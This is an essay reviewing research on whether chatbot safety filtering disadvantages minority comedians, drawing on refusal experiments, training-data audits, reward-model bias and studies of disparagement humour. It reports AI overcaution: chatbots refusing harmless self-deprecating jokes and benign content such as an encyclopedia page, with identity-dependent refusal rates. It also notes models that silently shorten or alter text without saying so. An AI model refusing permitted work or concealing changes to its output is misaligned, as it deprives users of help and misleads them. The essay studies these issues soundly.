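| Deaf people | −35.0 | −20.0 | −27.5 | −25.0 | −6.3 |
| Women | −20.0 | −16.3 | −20.0 | −10.0 | 5.0 |
| White people | −36.3 | −33.8 | −42.5 | −21.3 | −1.3 |

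If the deaf comedian says that the speaker is deaf, these models are much more likely to write her joke. This is evidence against pure refusal by name, since a model that responded only to the target would treat her request like anyone else's.

The table shows changes in refusal rates, and a large fall from a high rate can still leave a high rate. The published numbers are enough to calculate GPT-4o's actual counts for jokes about black people. The model refused 75 of the 80 requests that named a white speaker, which was 10 percentage points, or 8 requests, more than the 67 it refused when no speaker was named. Naming a black speaker lowered the count from 67 by 35 points, or 28 requests, to 39.

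| Request to GPT-4o | Refused |
|---|---|
| White speaker, joke about black people | 75 of 80 |
| No speaker named, joke about black people | 67 of 80 |
| Black speaker, joke about black people | 39 of 80 |
| Black speaker, joke about white people | 40 of 80 |

A black user who mentioned his identity could therefore expect about as many refusals for jokes about black people as for jokes about white people. When the user didn't mention it, GPT-4o refused at least 27 of the 40 friendly requests.

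The paper doesn't give equivalent numbers for white speakers joking about white people, but a rough estimate is possible. Naming a black speaker made no significant difference to refusals of jokes about white people on any model, so GPT-4o probably refused around 40 requests for such jokes when they named no speaker. Naming a white speaker cut refusals by 27, leaving about 13. The true figure could be anywhere from near zero to 25, but even 25 is well below the 39 refusals for black speakers joking about black people.

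Refusal rates differed similarly by religion. The four stricter models refused roughly 46 per cent of Muslims' jokes about Muslims and 28 per cent of Christians' jokes about Christians. These figures are estimates worked back from the models' averages.

This is the best support in the study for the comedians' complaint. The models seem to have favoured people from the majority who joked about themselves. They did not favour the majority in general, since they refused white people's jokes about black people more often than any other combination in the table. This would be consistent with the workshop, where comedians noticed that a chatbot wrote a white man's monologue after refusing one about an Asian woman.

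The 39 refusals don't prove the comedians' case, because the requests included hostile jokes as well as friendly ones. A black comedian is unlikely to ask for a joke that attacks black people as lazy. If GPT-4o refused nearly all the hostile requests and wrote nearly all the friendly ones, the refusals would be no loss to comedy. The comedians have a strong case if it refused many of the friendly ones. The researchers have the data to settle this by splitting the results by intent.

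The requests differ from a comedian's in other ways. Many treat the speaker as a character ("a joke from a…"), and only some have the user say "I am". They ask for single jokes, while the workshop comedians wanted monologues. Each request names only one identity per person, so the experiment doesn't show how chatbots respond when a speaker is both Asian and a woman. The separate figures for Asian people and women differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate for Asian women.

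### The same joke, judged by who tells it

Two further experiments by Kim and colleagues kept the joke fixed and changed only the people involved. In the first, the models read that one person had told another a joke, and had to say whether the intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. The researchers used 400 jokes that mention no identity at all. They scored a malicious verdict as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1, and averaged the difference between the two directions:

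B(A, B) = average of [V(A→B) − V(B→A)].

The models labelled the intent malicious 46.2 per cent of the time when an able-bodied person spoke to a disabled person, and 21.4 per cent of the time in the reverse case. If all the other verdicts were benign, the average of V, the score for one joke, would be −0.076 in the first case and −0.572 in the second, a difference of 0.496. The reported difference is close to this, at 0.501, because the models hardly ever used the label "uncertain".

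The most worrying finding is that the models tended not to express uncertainty. A sensible reader given only a harmless joke and the identities of the speaker and listener would say that she couldn't tell whether it was malicious. The models gave a verdict anyway and based it partly on those identities, which mattered even more when the joke mocked a third group. The models judged a joke about Chinese people malicious 73.1 per cent of the time when a white person told it to a black person, and 44.3 per cent when a black person told it to a white person.

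The models' more lenient judgments of minority speakers also reflected a stereotype, which comedians who benefit from the leniency might dislike. Models described a poor person's joke to a wealthy listener as self-defeating humour 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent when the wealthy person told it. They showed a similar gap between fat and skinny speakers, though none of the jokes was about money or weight.

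In the second experiment, the models played the listener and replied to the joke. GPT-4o then rated each reply's warmth towards the joke from 1 to 5. Across 118,400 replies, jokes told by privileged people to marginalised people averaged 3.07, and jokes told in the other direction averaged 3.65. The models were most receptive when the two people were friends and least receptive when a subordinate told the joke to a boss.

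I find this result less troubling than the one about intent. People react differently to the same joke depending on who tells it, and a model asked to play a particular listener should probably reflect that. Kim and colleagues also say that identical treatment is not the goal. A low rating could also come from a reply that broke character. In one example, a model was supposed to reply as someone who had just heard a pun about a Mexican restaurant, but it said that it didn't feel comfortable.

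Grok had seldom shown much asymmetry in its refusals, but in these experiments a faster version of it showed the largest gap of the five models in how warmly it received jokes. It was also about as suspicious of privileged speakers as the other models were. Removing a model's refusals may therefore leave its assumptions about social groups in place, and those assumptions could still affect the jokes it writes.

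### Fewer refusals since 2024

Most of the models in the joke experiment were old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the versions of Claude and GPT-4o dated from 2024. Tests on other sensitive material suggest that chatbots have since become more willing to answer.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each, on subjects such as transgender athletes and reparations for slavery. Twenty-four were for the arguments behind a position, and forty were for a Facebook post promoting one. The think tank had run a smaller version of the test on three companies' models in February 2024. The table shows the share of requests the models accepted.

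| Company | All requests, 2024 | All requests, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 | Facebook posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 33% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 56% | 68% |

The posts are the better comparison for comedy, because the user wants something to publish in a chosen voice. Nearly all the remaining refusals were also for posts. In 2025, all three companies' models accepted every request for arguments, but Anthropic's still refused about two in five requests for posts. Grok 4 accepted all 64 requests, which fits its small gaps in the joke experiment.

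The trend is probably real, since Anthropic's and Google's rates roughly doubled, but the exact size of the changes is uncertain because the researchers had added new requests since 2024 and sent each request only once. None of the requests asked for a joke, so a model that will argue either side of a debate about transgender athletes may still refuse a trans comedian's joke about her own locker room.

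OpenAI's models also refused less in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeatedly asked chatbots to copy out 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 1.2 per cent.

Most of that difference has little to do with sensitive content. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the page as a reason in 69.8 per cent of its refusals, and GPT-5 in only 5.2 per cent. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 (3.9 × 0.302) and 1.1 per cent for GPT-5 (1.2 × 0.948), so on these figures GPT-5 was hardly more likely to repeat difficult material. Length may sometimes not have been the real reason, however. GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long, but in more than 380 instances over repeated rounds of testing, it copied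 out a longer page.

One of the encyclopedia pages that GPT-5 refused was "Ethnic stereotype". The refusal message cited derogatory stereotypes about protected groups and offered a neutral summary. The page describes stereotypes to explain them, much as a satirist repeats them to mock them. An encyclopedia is among the safest settings for a stereotype, so GPT-5 might well have been more likely to refuse a comic monologue that quoted the same ones.

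The rates also leave out answers that didn't repeat the page but didn't openly refuse either. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer models increasingly summarised the text, removed parts of it, or agreed to repeat it and then stopped partway. OpenAI has described deliberately moving from flat refusals to safe partial answers. That is often an improvement when someone asks about a dangerous chemical, but for a comedian, a falling refusal rate may partly reflect more answers that change or shorten the text without saying so, which are harder to notice and count.

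A model's behaviour can also change within weeks and without an announcement. GPT-5 had refused none of the abortion pages until early September 2025, when it refused a fifth of them. GPT-4.1 became stricter on the subject soon afterwards. It had repeated a page on anti-abortion movements, but when the researchers sent that page 100 more times, it refused 75 times. A comedian whose request is refused one day and accepted a few days later may have run into a change of policy or chance, and she would need many attempts to tell which.

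### What current models report

In recent documents, Anthropic describes over-refusal, its term for refusing harmless requests, as rare. It reported very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, and placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

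These statements are encouraging, but none is about identity humour. The September document has separate tests for political even-handedness, biased answers to questions, and elections, but none for jokes. If few of the test requests were for comedy, frequent refusals of a disabled comedian's material would barely affect the average. The company also decides which requests count as harmless, and people disagree about whether a rude joke about one's own disability does.

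The outside tests described here of how OpenAI's and Google's chatbots refuse requests on social issues ended in September 2025, and they did not cover jokes either. The experiment by Kim and colleagues would be fairly easy to repeat on newer models because its code and data are public. A version for comedians would have users describe themselves in the first person and would report results for friendly and hostile requests separately.

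It would need to keep the hostile requests, because a model can refuse less often by being less careful. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. Safety instructions that the company adds on its own website improved the results there. A comedian who uses the same model through another company's writing app may therefore get different answers.

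## How filtering can favour majority voices

According to Mirowski and colleagues' summary, participants in the 2023 workshops thought that filtering "reinforced hegemonic viewpoints", the outlook of groups that already dominate, by erasing minority groups and their perspectives. A refused joke wastes a few minutes of one comedian's time, but if the participants are right, filtering also affects people who never use a chatbot, because it changes what others write and perform.

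According to this argument, developers remove a disproportionate share of minority writing from the training data. Training then combines many human raters' preferences into one standard that follows the most common taste, so the model's default voice becomes the majority's. Writers drop or soften the material it blocks. Because millions of people use the same few models, much of their writing comes out alike.

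The conclusion could be true even if parts of the argument for it are false. A model trained on very little minority writing would have a majority voice even without filtering. Loosening the filters would then do little good, so it matters how much of the problem comes from filtering.

### What a list of bad words removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that developers have used to train several language models. To keep out offensive material, C4's makers had discarded every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. It includes "sex" and slurs that some groups have reclaimed.

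The researchers used a program that estimates which variety of English a page most resembles. African American English is a variety with its own consistent grammar, in which "He at home" is a complete sentence. The program's "White-aligned" category includes most edited prose, so it would usually include a black journalist's article.

| Variety of English | Pages the list removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
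|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list was also crude. Only 31 per cent of a sample of the discarded pages fell into mainly sexual clusters, while other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. When the researchers read a small sample, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 36 per cent of the pages mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian". Most of these pages did contain material the list was meant to remove, though a comedian might want a model to be trained on some of it.

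The removal of minority text has been measured in C4, but it explains less of that text's scarcity than one might conclude from the table. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the pages in African American English in C4 with and without the word list. The list cut them from about 11 in every 10,000 pages to about 8. This is a large proportional loss, but a model trained on C4 without the word list would still have seen very little African American English. Both versions had already gone through other cleaning, including automatic language detection, which may also have removed such pages.

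The true numbers are probably even lower. Native speakers of African American English checked pages that the program had assigned to that dialect and found its features in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Some groups were scarce in C4 for reasons unrelated to offensive words. Google's patent archive contributed more text than any other website. Sites hosted in India supplied only 3.4 per cent as many pages as sites hosted in the United States, even though India has tens of millions of English speakers. Some Indian publishers use servers abroad, so the real gap may be smaller. An Indian comedian's references can be missing from a model's output without any filter blocking them if they rarely appeared in its training data.

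### Newer filters and lost slang

Many newer collections use classifiers that score each page for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and mainstream English, the variety common on sites like Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the pages in African American English lower scores on average, so a developer who kept only the highest-scoring pages would lose more of them than mainstream English pages, by an amount that depends on the cut-off.

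Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Transcripts are rare online, however, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do. They also doubt the quality of the text that remains. Annotators judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating black slang to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." A model trained on such text may give a black comedian who asks for her own voice something closer to an advertiser's imitation of it.

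Some evidence on queer slang weighs against blaming safety filters. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, and 33 volunteers checked part of the collection. The paper measured how well small language models predict such sentences, which indicates how familiar the models are with the slang. The models did worst on slang from drag and non-binary communities, and did worse on terms from black and Latin American queer communities than on terms with no ethnic association.

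Dolma, an open training collection, comes with its own filters, so Veloso and colleagues could compare each slang term's filter scores with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted the term. Toxicity scores were not significantly related to the model's accuracy, but the model predicted terms with lower quality scores less well. The researchers conclude that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, may be what keeps queer slang out of training data.

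That conclusion needs caution, because slang differs from edited prose and would get low quality scores and be hard to predict even if no filter had removed any of it. But if the conclusion is right, quality filters are responsible rather than safety filters. Developers use quality filters to remove badly written pages, and most toxic text survives them, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). Quality filtering could therefore remove drag queens' vocabulary from the training data and leave most of the abuse in.

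The same study found that word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women most. In four cases out of five, the named people who lost the most content were Western women. This fits an explanation based on gender better than one based on Western dominance, and a single term such as "majority" describes both poorly.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested whether filters at different stages catch the same text. They ran web sentences through four data filters, including C4's word list, and three moderation classifiers. The word list agreed moderately with two of the classifiers (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5) and weakly with the third. If the list would have kept a text out of training, a moderation classifier is therefore more likely to block something similar when a chatbot writes it. The systems flagged one sentence that human readers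 would have kept, in which a critic praised two film characters, a young lesbian and a black drag queen.

The paper's main comparison is limited because it includes only sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged. Among these, the word list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those in the comparison group, and all three classifiers showed a gap in the same direction. The figures therefore show which filters caught the sentences about transgender people, not how often filters catch such sentences in general.

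Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the data filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the classifiers flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the students saw more borderline cases than a random sample would contain.

### The same model before and after detoxification

Audits of data do not show whether filtering changes what a model can write. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by applying four detoxification techniques to a single model, GPT-2. Everything else stayed the same, so the techniques must have caused any change.

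They measured perplexity, which is how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* words to which the model gives probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*).

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. One technique raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for harmless tweets in mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

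Stronger detoxification widened the gap between varieties of English. With another technique, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on mainstream English before any detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. The initial gap supports the explanation that data was scarce, but the filtering caused the increase.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English. One model's continuation was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The researchers trace the problem to the examples used to train the detoxification techniques to recognise toxicity. Identity words had become associated with abuse, as in moderation classifiers. Raters who don't know African American English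 also often mistake it for rudeness.

This is the best causal evidence in the chain, but it is old. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and developers of today's chatbots rely far more on human ratings than on these four techniques.

### One score for many tastes

A reward model is the second model in that training, the one that learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. It normally gives each answer one score, whoever is asking. Suppose the raters compare a risky joke about deafness with a bland one. Eighty per cent of deaf raters prefer the risky joke, as do 30 per cent of hearing raters. If a share *q* of the raters are deaf, the risky joke wins in this proportion of comparisons:

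0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*.

With one deaf rater in ten, the risky joke wins 35 per cent of the time. A standard reward model would therefore score it about 0.62 lower than the bland joke (ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62). A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would write the bland joke every time, including for deaf users and anyone else who preferred the risky one. Deaf people would have to make up more than 40 per cent of the raters for the risky joke to score higher. Real training usually penalises straying too far from the original model, which makes the outcome less absolute.

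The invented example shows how averaging could suppress a minority taste, but the majority here is a majority of raters, so a white comedian who likes jokes about death would be outvoted too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that companies reveal little about who their raters are. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether deaf or black raters are outvoted on jokes. The claim that averaging affects comedy this way is an inference.

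Mire and colleagues tested how 17 reward models handle African American English. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite them all in African American English. After the rewriting, the reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

The mistakes included both over-blocking and under-blocking. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model favoured a sympathetic answer if the question was in mainstream English and a refusal if it was in African American English. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, another model favoured a refusal if the question was in mainstream English, but giving out a PIN if it was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

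All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the answers, even when the request was in African American English. A chatbot trained with such scores would learn to reply in mainstream English to a black comedian who writes in African American English. On text written by people, however, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

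The rewriting software may partly explain this contrast. Speakers had earlier rated the output of one of the rewriting tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given it lower scores because it was stilted. The test on human writing has a different weakness, because it mostly used tweets that weren't replies to a request, and reward models are built to score such replies. There is fairly good evidence that reward models are biased against African American English in replies, but not that they are biased against it in general.

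Some users may also prefer a mainstream default. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers found a chatbot that used their variety less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. People may well want a neutral voice for a tax question and their own voice in a stand-up routine, and one average score can't reflect both preferences.

### Who appears in a funnier picture

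The comedians' complaints about Western characters and viewpoints suggest that the chatbots' default voice was a majority one. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni studied a related default in pictures by having ChatGPT produce images from 150 prompts and then make each one funnier. PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* identifies the image generator as DALL-E, also made by OpenAI.

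In the funnier versions, stereotyped racial and gender groups appeared less often, while older people, visually impaired people and people with high body weight appeared more often. Saumure and colleagues describe race and gender as the more politically sensitive traits.

One explanation is that OpenAI had trained its systems to be careful about race and gender but had given less thought to age, weight and sight, so they avoided jokes about race and gender and fell back on jokes about the others. If so, this caution shifted stereotyped humour onto people with less protection, while racial minorities and women dropped out of the comic pictures.

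Both outcomes could disadvantage a minority comedian. A black comedian may find that funny pictures contain fewer people like her, and a blind comedian may find more people like him as the butt of the joke. The study doesn't establish that a safety filter caused either change. A generator could, for example, have learned to associate fatness with humour from old comic drawings and films, which contain plenty of jokes about fat people. Because the study tested images, it offers only indirect evidence about monologues.

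### What writers lose when they soften a joke

A filter can apply the same rule to everyone and still harm some groups more than others. Díaz and colleagues, whose work Mirowski and colleagues draw on, made this argument about offensive language in 2022. They point out that minorities use such language for their own purposes, such as reclaiming slurs and resisting oppression. A filter that removes the words therefore takes away a means of resistance from people who particularly need one.

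Suppose a banned word occurs in 8 per cent of queer comedians' acceptable jokes and 1 per cent of other comedians'. The ban then blocks eight times as large a share of the queer comedians' acceptable jokes. Each loss may also be worse, because a comedian who swears for rhythm can use another word, but one who is reclaiming a slur cannot replace it with a description of the slur.

Díaz and colleagues object convincingly to treating all profanity alike. Their argument doesn't show that minorities would gain from having no filter, because abusers aim the same words at them. It also doesn't establish how much resistance is lost when a chatbot won't use these words but a comedian can still say them on stage.

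It is unclear whether blocked writers soften their material, because neither the workshop study nor the paper by Xu and colleagues measured what writers do after a refusal. One workshop participant did reword a request to avoid "white supremacy", and Xu and colleagues argue that biased models push speakers of African American English into mainstream English. But writers might also keep their material and reword the request, change chatbots or write the joke themselves. Professional comedians seem the least likely to soften their material, since a distinctive voice is what they sell. Someone writing a wedding speech the night before may be more likely to do so.

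The closest experiment tested writing suggestions, not refusals. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. It often suggested pizza or sushi for the food, and it suggested Christmas for the festival.

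On average, Indian participants took 53 per cent of their text from the suggestions, and Americans took 42 per cent. The Indians also altered suggestions in slightly more of their texts, which suggests that the wording fitted them less well. Their writing became more like the Americans'. The change went beyond the choice of food. Indians who had suggestions also tended to describe their own dishes and festivals as a Western outsider might.

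The experiment is good evidence that a model's defaults can pull minority writers towards the majority, even when no filter has blocked anything. In a preliminary check, the model offered Indian suggestions once the writer had supplied an Indian context, so the pull is strongest on people who haven't yet decided what to say. The participants also had little reason to resist it, since they earned two dollars for the whole task. Comedians working on their own act would presumably be choosier about suggestions.

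### More alike, though not always more mainstream

Several studies have measured the growing similarity of AI-assisted writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers received story ideas from an AI. Readers judged the individual stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Comedy audiences would notice the similarity only after hearing several acts on the same night.

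The effect also appears in essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the difference. The paper also describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He, who compared people writing alone, with a plain language model and with a model trained on human feedback. This comparison can help separate the effect of training on feedback from the effect of using AI at all. Mirowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which instruction-tuned models reduced the variety of co-written texts.

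Better prompting can make AI-written fiction less uniform. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared AI-written stories using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same numerical representation of their content and falls as they diverge. The average similarity was 0.682 with a basic prompt and 0.580 when each prompt included an individual author's biography. Newer models were not notably more varied than older ones with the basic prompt, so adding author biographies may increase variety more than switching to a newer model.

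Stories can become more alike without becoming more like the majority's, because they could all drift towards a style that no social group uses. Of these experiments, only the one with Indian and American writers also measured the direction of the drift, and it tested a single pair of countries. The last step of the argument is therefore well supported if it means that people who use the same model write more alike, but much less so if it means that they all write more like the majority.

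### Broad appeal and weak jokes

Two alternatives to the filtering explanation are thin training data and companies' desire for products that please as many people as possible. Several workshop participants suspected the second, and one remarked that something made to fit everybody "probably will end up being nobody's favorite thing". A company could remove every rule about hate and still train its chatbot to tell jokes that most customers find pleasant. This would disadvantage anyone with unusual taste as well as minority comedians.

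A third possibility, that the chatbots were bad at comedy, was reasonable in 2023 but has become less convincing. Axios' *AI asks* (2025) reports a study in which nearly 70 per cent of participants found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones, though it adds that models still produce a limited range of humour. In another experiment, described in Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows*, people rated GPT-4o's memes funnier on average than human memes, but humans made the best ones. One would expect a system trained to please the typical rater to score well on average but produce few outstanding jokes, so these results fit the commercial explanation fairly well.

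In the joke experiment by Kim and colleagues, refusals changed with the identities in the request. Neither commercial taste nor weak ability easily explains this. A model that was simply bad at comedy would write poor jokes whichever identities were named. Filtering is therefore the best explanation for that part of the comedians' complaint, while limited data and broad appeal may explain more of the blandness and the Western names.

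Dodge and colleagues published the C4 dataset both with and without its word-list filter, which makes a cleaner test of data filtering possible. A researcher could train the same model on each version and have black, Hispanic and gay comedians judge the jokes. If the two models wrote equally bland material, the word list would be a minor cause of the blandness. The studies of data filters described effects on text or on a model's predictions, but none had comedians judge the resulting jokes.

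None of this research has tested whether the effect reaches audiences either. Stand-ups discard most of a chatbot's output, then test the rest on a small crowd and rewrite it, and each step could undo the model's influence. Bookers who have heard several similar acts may even prefer one that sounds different. Greeting cards, advertisements and social media captions go through less editing, so a model's default towards majority voices is more likely to reach the public through them than through stand-up.

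## When jokes about minorities do harm

A hostile joke from an AI tool can reach the public with as little editing as a bland one, and it can hurt people who never used the tool or agreed to the risk. A writer whose joke is wrongly blocked loses some help, but she can still write the joke herself. If jokes about minorities do serious harm, this difference is a strong argument for a strict filter.

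### Jokes as permission

The psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson set out the main theory of how jokes that belittle a group do harm in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004). Their prejudiced norm theory assumes that prejudiced people usually hide their views where they expect disapproval. A belittling joke encourages listeners to stop being critical and treat the subject as play. Listeners who go along with it accept, for the moment, that the people around them don't take prejudice against the group seriously. Those who already dislike the group are the most likely to go along, and they then feel freer to act on their dislike.

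The theory implies that the danger of a joke depends on its audience, but not that a joke turns a tolerant person into a bigot. A routine that is harmless at a club night for deaf people could do harm on a website full of people who despise them.

Psychologists tested the theory by asking 101 non-Muslim Americans to imagine working in a clothes shop. One group read five jokes told by their imagined colleagues, including two that mocked Muslims. A second group read serious remarks expressing the same contempt, and a third read only harmless jokes. Everyone then read about a manager who refused to let a new Muslim employee serve customers in a burqa, and rated how bad they would feel if they had done the same.

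After the anti-Muslim jokes, people who were more prejudiced against Muslims expected to feel much less bad than less prejudiced people did (a standardised slope of −0.63, where 0 would mean no relationship). The slope was −0.17 after the serious remarks and −0.07 after the harmless jokes, and neither differed significantly from zero. So the anti-Muslim jokes seem to have had an effect that the openly contemptuous remarks did not, and a filter that blocked only the remarks would have missed the text that had it.

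The experiment supported the theory's explanation less strongly. Participants also estimated how harshly other people in the shop would judge the manager. The link between prejudice and these estimates did not differ significantly between the groups, although a further analysis suggested that the perceived norm played a part.

In a later experiment, 162 white heterosexual students read jokes about gay men, jokes about racists or harmless jokes, and then divided $21,600 of budget cuts among four student organisations. After the jokes about gay men, students with more anti-gay prejudice made larger cuts to a gay organisation. Jokes about racists had no comparable effect on cuts to a group devoted to the advancement of white people. The researchers suggest that people already feel free to express dislike of racists, so a joke does not make them feel any freer. Many people have mixed feelings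 about Muslims, women or gay people, and they look to those around them to judge how acceptable it is to express prejudice.

This evidence gives chatbots some reason to be stricter about jokes on vulnerable groups, as the models in the speaker-swapping experiment were. But the reason applies only to jokes that belittle. These experiments did not test a Muslim's affectionate joke about fasting, so they do not support refusing one.

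A joke can also harm a group it doesn't name. In another experiment in the series, jokes about terrorists strengthened the link between disliking Muslims and denying privileges to imaginary Muslim prisoners. A filter that looked for the names of minority groups would have let those jokes through.

### A finding that did not replicate

Manuela Thomae and a colleague reported in 2013 that after reading sexist jokes, men who were hostile to women were more likely to say they would have acted like the man in a date-rape scenario. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, tried twice to repeat this result. They tested 530 men in total, compared with 107 participants in the original study, and published their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Some of the men read four sexist jokes and one non-sexist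 joke, and the rest read one sexist joke and four non-sexist ones.

The jokes made almost no difference to the men's average ratings. In the first replication these were 2.36 after mostly sexist jokes and 2.40 after mostly non-sexist ones, and in the second they were 2.08 and 2.03. The researchers then combined the original study with both replications and calculated a Bayes factor for the claim about hostile men:

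BF = P(data | the jokes have the effect) / P(data | they have no effect) = 0.04.

The data were therefore about 25 times as probable without the effect as with it, given the researchers' assumptions about its size.

The replications also had flaws. McLatchie and Thomae did not check whether participants were paying attention, and the men rated even the control jokes as fairly sexist. Everyone read at least one sexist joke, so the design could not detect an effect that a single joke is enough to produce. The researchers conclude that this finding doesn't hold up, but leave open whether jokes release prejudice in milder ways.

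The experiments with jokes about Muslims and gay people deserve some of the same suspicion, because they also had modest samples and several of their main results were only just statistically significant. They measured reactions in the same session as the jokes. Most experiments on political humour have likewise tested only short-term effects, according to *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians*. The theory is plausible, but treating it as settled when setting a filter would be a mistake.

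*Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of health cartoons, cites earlier research suggesting that mere exposure to disparaging jokes may not change people's attitudes, but that telling them can strengthen the teller's stereotypes. If so, someone who asks a chatbot for such jokes and repeats them may be more affected than their audience.

Jokes can also hurt the people they are about, even if no listener's behaviour changes. In research described in an Oxford University Press blog post (2024), teenagers encountered an average of 3.49 incidents of racial or ethnic humour among their friends over three weeks. Teenagers who were prone to anxiety felt more socially anxious on the day of a joke and the next day, even when they dismissed it as harmless. Those who were not generally anxious felt more anxious when they had made the joke about themselves.

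That last result suggests that jokes about one's own group can do harm, but it may not apply to comedians. A teenager may mock her own ethnicity because her friends expect it, while a comedian chooses her subject and controls how the audience hears it.

### Satire that some viewers take at face value

Jokes meant to mock bigotry can also appeal to bigots. The 1970s American sitcom *All in the Family* centred on Archie Bunker, a prejudiced man the writers meant to ridicule. The psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach asked viewers about him. According to The New Republic's *Watching Colbert makes people more conservative*, 42 per cent of the 237 high-school students they questioned thought Archie usually won, and 35 per cent saw nothing wrong with his ethnic slurs. The more prejudiced students were more likely to admire him.

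Prejudiced and unprejudiced students found *All in the Family* equally funny. Comedians test their material by whether people laugh, but laughter doesn't show whether an audience is laughing at a bigoted character or with him. According to Longreads, Vidmar and Rokeach also studied adults, and most of the bigoted viewers did not see the programme as satire. The study can't establish that Archie Bunker, the bigoted main character, made anyone more prejudiced, since these viewers may have held the same views before they saw him.

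*The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) reported something similar about *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert parodied a conservative television host without breaking character. The researchers showed 332 students a three-minute clip of him arguing with a liberal journalist. The more conservative the students were, the more likely they were to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Conservatives and liberals again found him about equally funny.

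Political views had a modest effect, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in how sincere students thought Colbert was, after allowing for factors such as sex and age. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think he meant what he said, so knowing the performer seems to help. Audiences don't have that knowledge when a joke circulates without its author's name.

An experiment by Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris, described in The New Republic, tested whether satire can shift opinions. They divided more than 800 students into three groups, which watched Colbert, a real conservative host or nothing. Those who watched Colbert became more sympathetic to conservative positions, as did those who watched the real host. The researchers asked for the students' opinions immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

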